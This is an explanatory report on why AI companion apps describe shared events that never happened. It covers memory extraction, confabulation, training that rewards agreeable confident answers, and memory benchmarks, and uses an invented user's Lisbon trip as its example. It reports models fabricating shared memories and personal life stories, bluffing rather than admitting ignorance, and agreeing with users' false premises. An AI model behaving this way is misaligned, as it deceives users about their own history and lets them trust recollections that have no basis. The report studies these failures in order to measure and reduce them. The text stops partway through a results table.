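# False recollection of shared history in long-running AI companions

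## How an AI companion remembers, and what counts as a false recollection

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or daily company over months or years. Some people use a dedicated app such as Replika, and others use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Memory is a large part of the appeal. Replika's app-store listing advertises a companion that "remembers your people, plans, and goals". But companions sometimes describe conversations, promises and outings that never took place, as fluently as they describe real ones. A false recollection is a statement that the companion presents as a memory but that the record of past chats does not support.

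The shared history of a user and their companion is what they have said and done together, as shown in the full chat record. It gets long quickly. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's real conversations with a companion app, 27,218 messages in all. The longest of the ten relationships runs to 12,627 messages in 115 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the test messages depended on anything outside the current thread, but the information those messages needed was a median of 2,157 messages earlier. By reading nothing but the latest messages, a companion would find the right one in 95.9% of all cases. For information from far back, its success rate would fall to 2.2%. Because messages that test its memory are rare, though hard, a companion can seem to remember well for weeks with very little memory.

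### A model that keeps nothing between replies

An AI companion's replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model retains nothing of the conversation after it finishes a reply, so the software around it has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless" and says developers always send the full history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives the example of a knock-knock joke, in which the developer's program must resend "knock knock" and "Who's there?" along with "Orange" before the model can respond. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on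 their own servers, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input at every turn.

Anthropic also notes that a developer can write the model's earlier turns. The model receives a transcript with its side of the conversation already filled in and continues from there. If someone inserted a fond remark that the companion never made, the next reply would most likely build on it.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what the weights hold, a lossy compression of the training text. Contextual memory is the text currently in the model's input. External memory is whatever the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, profiles and notes, and adds to the input when needed. These distinctions correct two opposite misconceptions, that the chatbot itself grows with every chat and that each reply starts from nothing.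 "Stateless" means only that the weights stay fixed. When a companion asks about a user's dog by name, the name has normally just passed through the model's input.

A model's context window is the text it can read when it writes a reply. Developers measure the window's maximum size in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing what chatbots have stored, gives a maximum of 400,000 to 1 million tokens for leading models. If messages average 40 tokens, which is a guess, the longest relationship in *RealCompanion* would total about 500,000 tokens. Four months of heavy use might therefore just fit, but several years would not.

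Giving the model the whole history has other drawbacks besides size. The same paper cites studies in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context, and rereading everything takes more computation with each reply. There is also some evidence that notes work better. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured memory for companions with feeding the model the whole raw history. The structured memory raised emotional intelligence scores by 11.4% (95% confidence interval 6.3% to 17.1%). The researchers were testing their own company's system, though two rival methods also beat the raw history. A language model did the scoring, and the scores measured emotional intelligence, not whether the companion recalled the past accurately.

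### From conversation to reply

Companions with long-term memory therefore tend to work from notes. A language model reads the conversation between user and companion and writes down what seems worth keeping, a step called extraction. Each note, usually a single sentence, is a memory entry. The entries go into a memory store, a database outside the model. When the user writes again, the software searches the store for entries relevant to the new message and places them in the context window with the latest messages, a step called retrieval. The model writes its reply from that text. The reply becomes part of the conversation, so the next round of extraction may draw on it too.

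Designs differ in the kinds of notes they keep. Fang and colleagues' system stores summaries of whole sessions, "episodic" memories of particular moments, and a consolidated description of the user. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* describes an earlier design, MemGPT, which borrows its layout from computer operating systems. The model works in a main context and fetches text from a larger external store.

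Real entries are hard to obtain because companies hold them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected some for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by asking 80 ChatGPT users to request their own data under European privacy law and donate it. The data contained 2,050 entries, such as a note that someone is preparing for a job interview. About half recorded something about the user's inner life, such as that one person had been lonely at times despite having friends and family. Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT wrote the rest unprompted.

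A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the memory entries as stated in or paraphrased from the user's words and 4% as unsupported. It gave some of the low ratings because it could not see files that users had uploaded. Still, extraction can record a plan as something that happened, and retrieval can return the wrong entry or miss the right one.

### Replika's account of its own memory

According to Replika's undated help pages, the app combines the company's own language models with third-party ones and scripted dialogue. Users can tap the companion's name and then "Memory" to read or remove saved facts about themselves, their pets and the people in their life. Replika also suggests asking the companion, "What do you know about me?"

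Beneath the visible list, Replika describes a deeper system that draws on patterns from the overall conversation history. Entries appear in the list automatically, and users can add their own. The companion uses both, but the company advises that memory works best when people leave it to run by itself. When the companion recalls something correctly, the user can upvote the message to reinforce the recollection. Deleting entries may damage the companion's recall of certain details, so the company recommends doing it only when necessary.

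This relies heavily on the user's judgment. A user who enjoys a story about last summer, or half believes it, can upvote it whether or not it happened. The advice against deleting entries is reasonable if they are right, but it also encourages the user to leave wrong ones in place. The Memory tab doesn't show the deeper layer.

Older recollections are even harder to check. According to Replika's *Is the chat history infinite*, users can see only the past four months of their chat history, and older conversations "cannot be displayed or retrieved". The companion still keeps everything it has learned since the beginning, but someone who doubts a recollection from last year can't check it against the original conversation in the app.

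### Mara and the trip to Lisbon

The following example is invented, and later sections will return to it. In March, Mara tells her companion that she might visit Lisbon with her sister in June, if her sister can get the time off. The companion replies that it sounds wonderful and asks what she would like to see. Mara says she wants to see the trams, then changes the subject to a quarrel at work. Her sister does not get the time off, so they stay at home, and Mara never tells the companion. One evening in November, the companion writes that it has been thinking about Mara's trip to Lisbon with her sister, and about the night Mara phoned it from there because she could not sleep.

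The chat record holds this much:

- a message from March in which Mara says she *might* go, on a condition
- the companion's question about what she wants to see, and her answer about the trams
- no further mention of Lisbon by either of them until November
- no phone call, from Lisbon or anywhere else

The sister is real, and so was the plan. The companion's recollection of the trip is based on something Mara said, but its recollection of the phone call has no basis.

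### Where the boundaries lie

A recollection counts as false when the chat log doesn't support it, even if the event it describes happened. Suppose Mara had gone to Lisbon after all and never told the companion. Its remark about the trip would be true but still a false recollection, because the companion had no basis for it. Philosophers of memory have reached a similar view of people. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity should not be part of the definition of an invented memory, since the same process can produce accurate or inaccurate accounts, and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also argues that such memories can be accurate. The word "false" is a little awkward here, but this definition lets anyone with the chat log apply the test without knowing where Mara spent June.

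Several other failures look like false recollection. If the companion asks Mara whether she has any brothers or sisters, it has forgotten, which may hurt her but doesn't invent any shared history. If it asks in November whether she still hopes to get to Lisbon in June, it is using a fact that was accurate in March but is now outdated.

Mixing up people is harder to classify. Suppose Mara had talked about a colleague's trip to Lisbon, and the companion later said that Mara had taken it. The trip is in the record, but the companion attached it to the wrong person. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* draws the same distinction in human memory between misremembering and confabulating. It compares misremembering to an optical illusion, in which the viewer misperceives something that is there, and confabulating to a hallucination, in which nothing is there. A companion can easily go from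 the first to the second, for example by adding "you rang me from the hotel" when there was no such call.

Many users also write stories with their companions, and Replika lists role-play among the abilities it is working to improve. If Mara and her companion act out an evening in a Lisbon bar, the companion remembers correctly when it later refers to the evening as a scene they played. It has a false recollection if it presents the evening as something that happened. Whether the system can tell the two apart depends on provenance, a record of who said something, when, and whether as fact, plan, guess or fiction.

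### Confabulation, and why it is not lying

Researchers often call errors of this kind confabulation, a term from neuropsychology for filling a gap in memory with invented detail, without intent to deceive. The word comes from a Latin verb for talking together, and accounts of its clinical origin differ. Merriam-Webster's *Confabulate* credits the psychiatric term to Eugen Bleuler in 1916. But *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea to Korsakoff's work on amnesic patients, and reports that Bonhoeffer was already dividing confabulations into types in 1901. One of his types, the "confabulation of embarrassment", covers a patient who compensates for a gap in memory.

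*Stranger than Fiction* describes such a patient, Henry, whose memory was impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which they are not. The adoption story explains away his first mistake, and he sincerely believes both. Mara's companion could likewise support one invention with another if she asked what she had said on the phone that night.

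A liar conceals what they know to be true, but nothing in the record gives Mara's companion a true account of June to conceal. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's errors as plausible fabrications without intent to deceive. (What the company behind a companion intends is a separate matter.) The paper also prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination", as does *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023), because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing.

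Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that come from absent memory, and "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant information. By that definition, a companion that had Mara's "might" in its context window and still spoke of the trip would show a semantic illusion. Both kinds of error count as false recollections in this report.

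False recollections in AI companions closely resemble patients' confabulations in how plausible they sound. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, most confabulations are plausible because patients build them largely from habits and repeated events that they mistake for single episodes. A listener who does not know the patient's history cannot pick them out. One patient, MG, told his radiologist that he had come to hospital only to accompany a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG needed a scan too. The radiologist did not suspect that the friend did not exist.

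The similarity to human confabulation does not extend to the underlying mechanisms, which De Boer and colleagues regard as fundamentally different. They place the likeness in observable behaviour, namely filling gaps and tending towards a coherent story. Henry can no longer retrieve his memories of thirty years of marriage, whereas a language model has no episodic memory to damage. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients also feel strongly that they are right, resist correction and act on what they believe. A companion's confident wording is not evidence that it has such a feeling.

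De Boer and colleagues seem to be mistaken on one detail. They call the stored memory of newer chatbots user-controlled, but ChatGPT wrote 96% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' sample unprompted. A companion's recollections can also be easier to check than a patient's, which the clinical comparison obscures. No transcript exists of Henry's marriage, but a companion's past is text, and anyone who still has the chat log can look up what Mara said in March.

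## Why a model describes a past it has no record of

Suppose Mara writes to her AI companion, "Remember that night we talked until it got light?" They never did. The software searches the memory store and finds nothing relevant, so the context window holds only a description of the character the model should play, the last few messages and Mara's question. The model could reply that it has no memory of such a night, but much in the way developers build and train these models favours describing it anyway, with invented details such as rain on the window.

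### What the question takes for granted

The question "Remember that night we talked until dawn?" presupposes that the conversation happened. Answering "no" or "I don't remember that night" still implies that it happened and the companion has forgotten it. An accurate reply has to reject the premise, for instance by saying that the companion has no record of any such conversation. Such replies are rarer and more awkward to write.

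A language model builds its reply one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far. The software usually picks one of the likelier ones. The probabilities reflect the training text, where people who ask "remember that night?" are mostly asking someone who was with them. In novels, letters and online chats, the usual answer is therefore some version of "of course", followed by a detail, so the training text probably has few examples of someone replying that the night never happened.

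Once the model has written "Of course I do," its next words have to fit that claim. It adds details that usually go with talking all night, such as tea going cold or a confession at three in the morning. Each detail constrains the ones after it, so the account becomes more specific while staying consistent. Like the patients' confabulations, it sounds plausible because its details are ordinary.

This explanation depends heavily on the wording of the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent facts for a more general reason, which would apply even if they did not write word by word. They compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid or an error. Any text generator can serve as a judge by accepting statements it assigns a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. They prove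 that the generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the judge's. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the judge can't reliably tell valid statements from errors, so the generator errs too. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

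A user's private past resembles a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and there are far more wrong ways to describe an evening. But the proof doesn't mean a model has to invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate the training text poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a proof that no language model can be free of such errors across all inputs. That doesn't explain Mara's case either, because her question has a correct reply that is easy to write. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. That leaves the question of why later training doesn't make the honest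 reply the usual one.

### Personas and training for agreeable replies

Companion apps typically place a persona prompt, a set of instructions describing the character, at the top of the context window. It might tell the model that it is warm and curious and has been close to Mara for two years. If Mara asks about a particular night, a character like that would remember it, so the model is unlikely to answer "I have no record of that", even if the prompt never mentions memory.

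A long conversation may keep a model in character even without the prompt. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) scored how far a model presents itself as the user's only support in conversations of up to 36 turns. In some conversations the model began by encouraging dependence, and in others by keeping boundaries. Chen then replaced the original instructions with generic ones and continued both kinds with the same neutral messages. Their scores stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The scores measured stance rather than recollection, and human raters agreed with them only at the extremes. Still, the result suggests that a companion can keep playing a devoted old friend after the instructions to do so are removed.

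Training on human preferences also encourages a model to describe a past it has no record of. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the main model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters mark down replies that admit ignorance, so this training favours fluent, confident ones. In one of the paper's examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model had no access to a clock but gave a time to the minute. When the user asked if it was sure, it apologised and said that it could not know. A companion might retract its account of an invented night just as readily, but a user who is enjoying the story has little reason to ask whether it is true.

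*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same incentive in terms of reward. A plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Raters also prefer replies that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. When a user asks about a night that never happened, a model that agrees has to invent what happened.

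DeVilling borrows Harry Frankfurt's notion of "bullshit", speech produced without regard for whether it is true, which fits the earlier point that a companion's confabulations are not lies. But *The Polite Liar* offers a philosophical argument and a few transcripts rather than measurements, and some evidence conflicts with it. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced certain hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise or look up such errors, but without the chat log they can't tell whether a particular user and companion once talked until dawn. Preference training therefore probably does less to correct a false recollection than a false claim about the moon landing.

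### Why most tests reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still bluff after this further training because developers tune them to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. A student who gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank should fill in every blank. Most AI benchmarks are scored the same way. They also give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking for clarification, so a companion that replied "Which night do you mean?" would score zero.

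Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up information. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on nearly every leaderboard. Letting the model search for information doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing useful, as is the case for Mara's companion.

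The penalty that would change this is easy to work out. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *k* points, and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when *p*(1 + *k*) is greater than *k*. The break-even confidence is therefore

*p* = *k* / (1 + *k*)

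| Cost of a wrong answer, *k* | Break-even confidence | Average score for answering at 10% confidence | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | −0.6 |

With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of 3 it needs to be right three times in four. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test's instructions: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the same formula solved for the penalty. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

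If an invented account of a night has a 1% chance of matching what happened, a penalty of just over one hundredth of a point per mistake is enough to make abstaining the better choice. But companion users may not impose even that. If Mara likes the story and upvotes it, the mistake is rewarded, so *k* in the formula is negative and answering scores better than abstaining however low the model's confidence. Developers who train on such reactions would be directly rewarding false recollections. Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users.

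A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't ensure that a model's wording shows how sure it is. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident on 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it phrases every answer as a flat "The answer is X", the user can't tell which 15 are wrong. A companion that might be mistaken about the night could describe it more tentatively, but that fits poorly with the usual warm tone of reminiscence.

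The incentive from test scoring is real, but it's harder to say how much of the problem it causes. Kalai and colleagues support their argument with proofs and the survey of benchmarks. They don't train the same model under two scoring rules, so they don't measure the size of the effect.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, already applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. A right answer adds 1 and a refusal adds nothing, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The firm also reports how often each model guesses when it does not know the answer. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The previous month, its *Gemini 4 Carbon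 is the new #1* (2026) put both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. Two Google models guessed far less often, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

A model can evidently know a lot without guessing often. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had the highest overall score on the benchmark at the time. It answered only about one question in twenty wrongly and declined the rest. Guessing rates can also change quickly between models from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Given differences this large, developers' training choices probably matter a good deal.

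Test scoring has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding wrong guesses on AA-Omniscience 5% of the weight in the October version of its general Intelligence Index. That is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues want, though accuracy on the same benchmark gets 10%.

AA-Omniscience tests facts about the world, not shared history, so a guessing rate of 59% on this benchmark may not indicate how often a companion would invent a shared event. A model's weights may hold fragments that suggest an answer about an obscure historical date, but they hold nothing about Mara's evenings. That could make her question easier to recognise as unanswerable. But Mara's question also implies that the event happened, which could encourage the model to invent details, whereas a quiz question about a date doesn't lend support to a wrong answer.

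### Tests with questions about things the user never mentioned

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test that comes closer, *LongMemEval*, with 500 questions about a simulated user's past chats with an assistant. Each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of history in the shorter version and 500 chat sessions, about 1.5 million tokens, in the longer one. The researchers wrote 30 of the questions by changing answerable ones to include a false premise. For example, the history might contain a dinner that Mara cooked for her sister, while the question asks what she cooked for her brother. The correct response is "I don't know", which they call abstention. A language model marks the replies. In a check of 30 abstention replies from each of two models, the marking model judged 29 and 27 correctly.

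Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial products, ChatGPT and Coze, but used an early question set with no false premises. Their results therefore measure how much the products forgot, but not whether they made things up.

*Drawing on Memory* (Stern and Nadel, 2026) tested memory designs for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 LongMemEval questions, 20 of them about things the user had never mentioned. An agent that stored plain facts abstained correctly on 95% of those 20. A second version paired each fact with an imagined scene, to make it easier to find later, and labeled each scene "Mnemonic depiction only. Not evidence." The researchers were able to grade this version on 19 of the 20 questions, and it abstained correctly on all of them. It is reassuring that the score did not fall, because storing invented scenes next to real facts seems likely to cause false recollections,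 but 19 questions can't rule out a small effect.

The researchers also ran the agent without any procedure for saving memories. With nothing to retrieve, it scored 100% on abstention but answered none of the other 80 questions. Such a companion would never invent a night with Mara, but it also could not remember a real one, so an abstention score means little without a recall score. Across all questions, the facts-only agent got 53.5% right and the agent with scenes got 73.7%. An earlier facts-only version scored 85% on abstention, answering three questions it should have declined.

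These results show that a recent model can decline to answer when its instructions are clear and the question is neutral. Stern and Nadel instructed their agent to say that it did not have the information stored whenever a search found nothing. Wu and colleagues instructed their simulated users to keep a neutral tone and not be overly enthusiastic. Mara's companion, by contrast, has a persona to maintain and a user who hopes it will say yes. OP-Bench, which the section on retrieval discusses, also includes false-memory questions. Long histories bring confident errors too, which are covered with the effects of months of use.

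### Models that make up their own life story

Chen's July 2026 study of how models present themselves to users also examined a behavior closely related to false recollection, in which models invent a past for themselves to build rapport. The first test found almost no such inventions. In its conversations, the user leaned on the model more and more heavily, which gave it no particular cue to talk about itself. Chen then switched to material in which a user describes a real experience and asks the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it replies, invented something about its own life on about 40% of these turns. The inventions included pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a particular mother. They appeared about as often in the replies (36%) as in the working (39%).

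Role-play explains only part of this, since the rate was still 22% under a plain assistant prompt. A single instruction telling the model that it has no past cut the rate from 39% to 1%. An unrelated instruction had no such effect, so the content of the instruction mattered, not just the addition of one.

The rise from almost none to 40% shows that a test can miss a strong tendency if its conversations never prompt it. LongMemEval's neutral questions, for example, might understate how readily a companion invents a memory when a user says an affectionate "remember when", though none of these studies compared the two kinds of question directly.

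Chen could not establish whether invented life stories make users more dependent. The comparison used only 19 dialogues and gave a Bayes factor of about 1.1, meaning the results were almost equally likely with or without an effect. Chen makes no causal claim but still counts the inventions as deception, because a model has no childhood to describe. That judgment seems too strong for an app where the user has asked for a fictional character and knows it is one. It is more persuasive for the plain assistant prompt, where nobody had asked for a character.

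The study's 40% figure comes from one model and from material chosen to bring the behaviour out, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is in ordinary chat. All the conversations were either model-generated or taken from a public collection of emotional-support dialogues, and none came from users of a companion app.

Chen also treats a model's invented biography as separate from inventions about the user, and did not test questions about a shared past. Models probably also invent a shared past because the user offers an experience and invites them to match it. But the remedy doesn't transfer directly, because a model can safely deny having had a childhood, while Mara's companion does have a past with her. In March they did talk about the trams in Lisbon, so a companion instructed to deny all shared history would be wrong. Its instructions would have to limit it to recollections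 supported by a message or memory entry in the context window, which helps only if the entries are accurate.

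## How events that never happened get written into memory

A companion that describes only what its memory entries contain can still tell a user about a trip she never took, because a language model wrote those entries and may have made mistakes. Users rarely see the entries being written, since the model does this in the background, after each message or at the end of a session. They discover a mistake only if the companion later mentions it.

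### What goes in and what comes out

In *AgentMemGate*, Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026) describe a design in which the extraction model receives instructions, the user's latest message, the time and the conversation so far. It returns each fact as a person, an attribute and a value, such as the user, their grocery store and "Trader Joe's". The software then looks for a matching slot in the user's profile. Each slot holds one current value, so if someone says they might switch to Trader Joe's and the model records only the store's name, the new entry replaces the one for the store they actually use.

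Other systems store sentences. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026), a test of memory systems, gives a sample entry saying that a simulated user called Martin "is considering a career change". The entry also has a timestamp, an importance score, the older entry it replaces and a type, which can be persona, relationship or event. The "event" type covers plans as well as things that happened. No field records whether something was a fact, a plan or a game, so that information survives only if the sentence keeps a word like "considering".

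Memory entries often lose important details when they are shortened. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts". In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) argues that such losses happen because developers optimise for entries that are short, cheap and easy to find, and hedges, dates and speakers' names make an entry longer without changing its topic. Kwon had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words, with the doubt about one claim in brackets. The doubt survived in 21% of cases. In 28% the claim became a plain fact, and in the rest the claim disappeared. The 25-word limit was extreme, and in an early trial with a single short note the model dropped nothing.

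Memory entries seem more likely to lose a claim's original standing, such as who said it or how sure they were, when they come from casual talk than from business writing. Kwon reports figures from an earlier paper, *FACTWASH* (2026), in which this happened to 55% of entries drawn from conversational hearsay and 7% of those drawn from business email. Conversations with a companion are probably closer to the hearsay than to the email.

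### From "might visit" to "visited"

A memory system can record a hedged remark as fact even without a tight word limit. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversation into stored facts, alongside a store that keeps messages word for word. Both products rewrote a tentative remark about a colleague's promotion as fact in all ten trials, while the word-for-word store never did.

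Kwon also built sessions in which someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator, before the conversation moves on. When someone said later in the same session that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their entry. When nobody mentioned it again, both kept the confident version every time. Kwon used only four hand-built sessions of each kind, all about office permissions, but Mara's situation is much the same. She never tells her companion that the trip fell through, so nothing prompts a correction.

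Sharma and colleagues tested plans more directly, with written conversations in which a simulated user states a current fact, says they might change it, and returns in a later session. Some plans come true, some fall through and some stay open. The researchers compared two sets of extraction instructions. Of the plans that never came true, a literal version adapted from the published prompt of Graphiti (the engine inside a memory product called Zep) stored 87.5% as current facts while they were still open. A cautious version, adapted from Mem0's prompt, records a plan as a plan and made this mistake with only 2.5%. Each figure is based on 40 plans, but the gap is wide enough to show that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal.

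Good instructions may not be enough in a finished product, though. Sharma and colleagues also ran Mem0 and Graphiti complete, on 147 other conversations, and asked after every session about the user's current situation. Mem0 presented 35.2% of the pending plans as fact and Graphiti 27.3%. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the final questions correctly. A test that asks only at the end misses many of these errors, because by then some plans have come true and the premature entry has become right. Users can also repair an entry by saying that the plan is off. With the literal instructions, the share of false entries fell from 87.5% to 47.5% by the end of the conversation, which is about what one would expect if the abandoned plans got corrected and the open ones did not. Mara's plan stays open for good. (Filters that hold plans back until the user confirms them are among the remedies covered later.)

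In her case, the errors might build up as follows. The middle step assumes that the software periodically tidies its stored memories, as many systems do.

| When | What the model reads | What it writes | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Mara says she might visit Lisbon with her sister in June, if her sister can get time off | "Mara is going to Lisbon with her sister in June." | "might", and the condition |
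| July | The March entry, now that June is over | "Mara visited Lisbon with her sister in June." | Any sign that this was a plan |
| November | The companion's message about the trip and the late-night call | "Mara phoned from Lisbon one night because she could not sleep." | The fact that the companion said this, not Mara |

Extraction can also add things. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) inserted a passing remark about anxiety over numbers or forms into ordinary chats, such as one about organising a garage, and had five models write memory notes. Between 78% and 100% of the notes mentioned the anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% when the chat had no such remark. The remark did appear in the chats, but the notes recorded it as a lasting trait. It was less clear that the trait itself changed later answers, since for most of the models any earlier chat had a similar effect.

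A model can also combine true facts into a false one. Mara has a sister, talked about Lisbon and wanted to see the trams. An entry saying that the sisters rode the trams together would combine these facts into an event that never happened. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that such combinations can be harder to reject when the evidence is scattered across the history. But checking only the nearest passage would also reject entries that are supported elsewhere. When an entry's cited passages did not fully support it, a wider search of the history found the missing support nearly 60% of the time.

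Memory systems also make up details outright, at least with weak models. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Mem0 ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and each memory it built contained an average of 38.1 numbers that appeared nowhere in the session. A running summary and a search of the original messages, both using the same model, introduced none. Stronger models may do much better, but the comparison suggests that the extraction method matters too.

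### How an invention becomes evidence

In the table's last row, the model faithfully recorded something the companion had made up. Many systems extract memories from both sides of the conversation, so a companion's false recollection can enter the memory store in the same way as something the user said.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. In the next message, the user thanks it and gives the right names, "my friends Linda and Joseph", but the memory system still stores Mark. Mara might not even correct the story about the phone call. If she answers it with "you were so kind that night", the extraction model receives what looks like confirmation from both sides.

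Suppose in December she asks what they talked about on the phone. Unlike her question about the night they talked until dawn, this one matches an entry in the memory store. The companion can now base its description of the call on that entry, and it will probably add a detail, perhaps that Mara was worried about her job. The next extraction can store that detail too. An instruction to mention only what the memory entries support would not prevent this, because the entries do support it. The chat log also mentions the call, in the companion's own message from November, so anyone who checks has to look for the call itself rather than mentions of it.

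Confident wording can make models more likely to act on a false memory entry. Kwon gave five models a false note about Alice's role and had them decide on requests for access. When the note said she was an administrator, all five wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When it said she was "probably" one, three approved between 24% and 40%, and the other two approved none. Adding "a user states" to the unhedged note made a large difference for only one model. Deciding on access is very different from reminiscing, but if companions treat their entries the same way, they will accept a confident sentence about a phone call as a memory, regardless of who first said it.

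Later tidying is unlikely to remove the sentence. When a model rewrites an old memory, errors already in it carry over, a problem *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias". Most systems don't look for errors. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, planted 50 mistakes in a medical guideline, and six existing memory systems caught between one and seven of them. The researchers' own system caught 33 by comparing new entries with related old ones. This comparison might catch a wrong blood-pressure target, but nothing in Mara's store contradicts the phone call. If she upvotes the message, as Replika's users can, she strengthens it.

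### How HaluMem measures the problem

HaluMem provides the most direct evidence on how often memory systems store events that never happened, because it tests each stage of a system separately. Chen and colleagues generated 20 fictional users with jobs, tastes, friends and health troubles, then wrote their conversations with an assistant over ten to twenty years of simulated life. The conversations contain 14,948 "memory points", or facts that a good system should store, and come with 3,467 questions. Each user's history is about 160,000 tokens in the medium version and about a million in the long version, which adds unrelated questions and maths problems. Eight people checked more than half of the medium version's sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

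The researchers also planted 2,648 distractors. These are false statements, similar to true ones, that the assistant works naturally into the conversation and the user never confirms. The main scores are simple ratios:

- recall = facts stored correctly ÷ facts that the system should have stored
- weighted recall = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is a fact's importance and *sᵢ* is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no capture
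- accuracy = total score of all stored entries ÷ number of entries, with 1 for a fully supported entry, 0.5 for a partly supported one and 0 for an unsupported one
- False Memory Resistance (FMR) = distractors kept out of memory ÷ all distractors
- update omission rate = updates missed ÷ updates due
- wrong-answer rate = answers with invented or contradictory content ÷ all questions

Corresponding rates measure correct and wrong updates, and correct and missing answers. An F1 score, 2*RP* ÷ (*R* + *P*), combines recall *R* with precision *P*. Precision here is accuracy measured only on entries that match the reference facts.

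Chen and colleagues tested six systems: Mem0, Mem0 with facts stored as a graph, Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. Each cell below gives the medium result, then the long one, in per cent. Zep offers no way to list what it extracted from a session, so it has no extraction scores.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | FMR | Updates missed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 56.8 / 87.7 | 74.0 / 98.5 | 19.2 / 17.3 |
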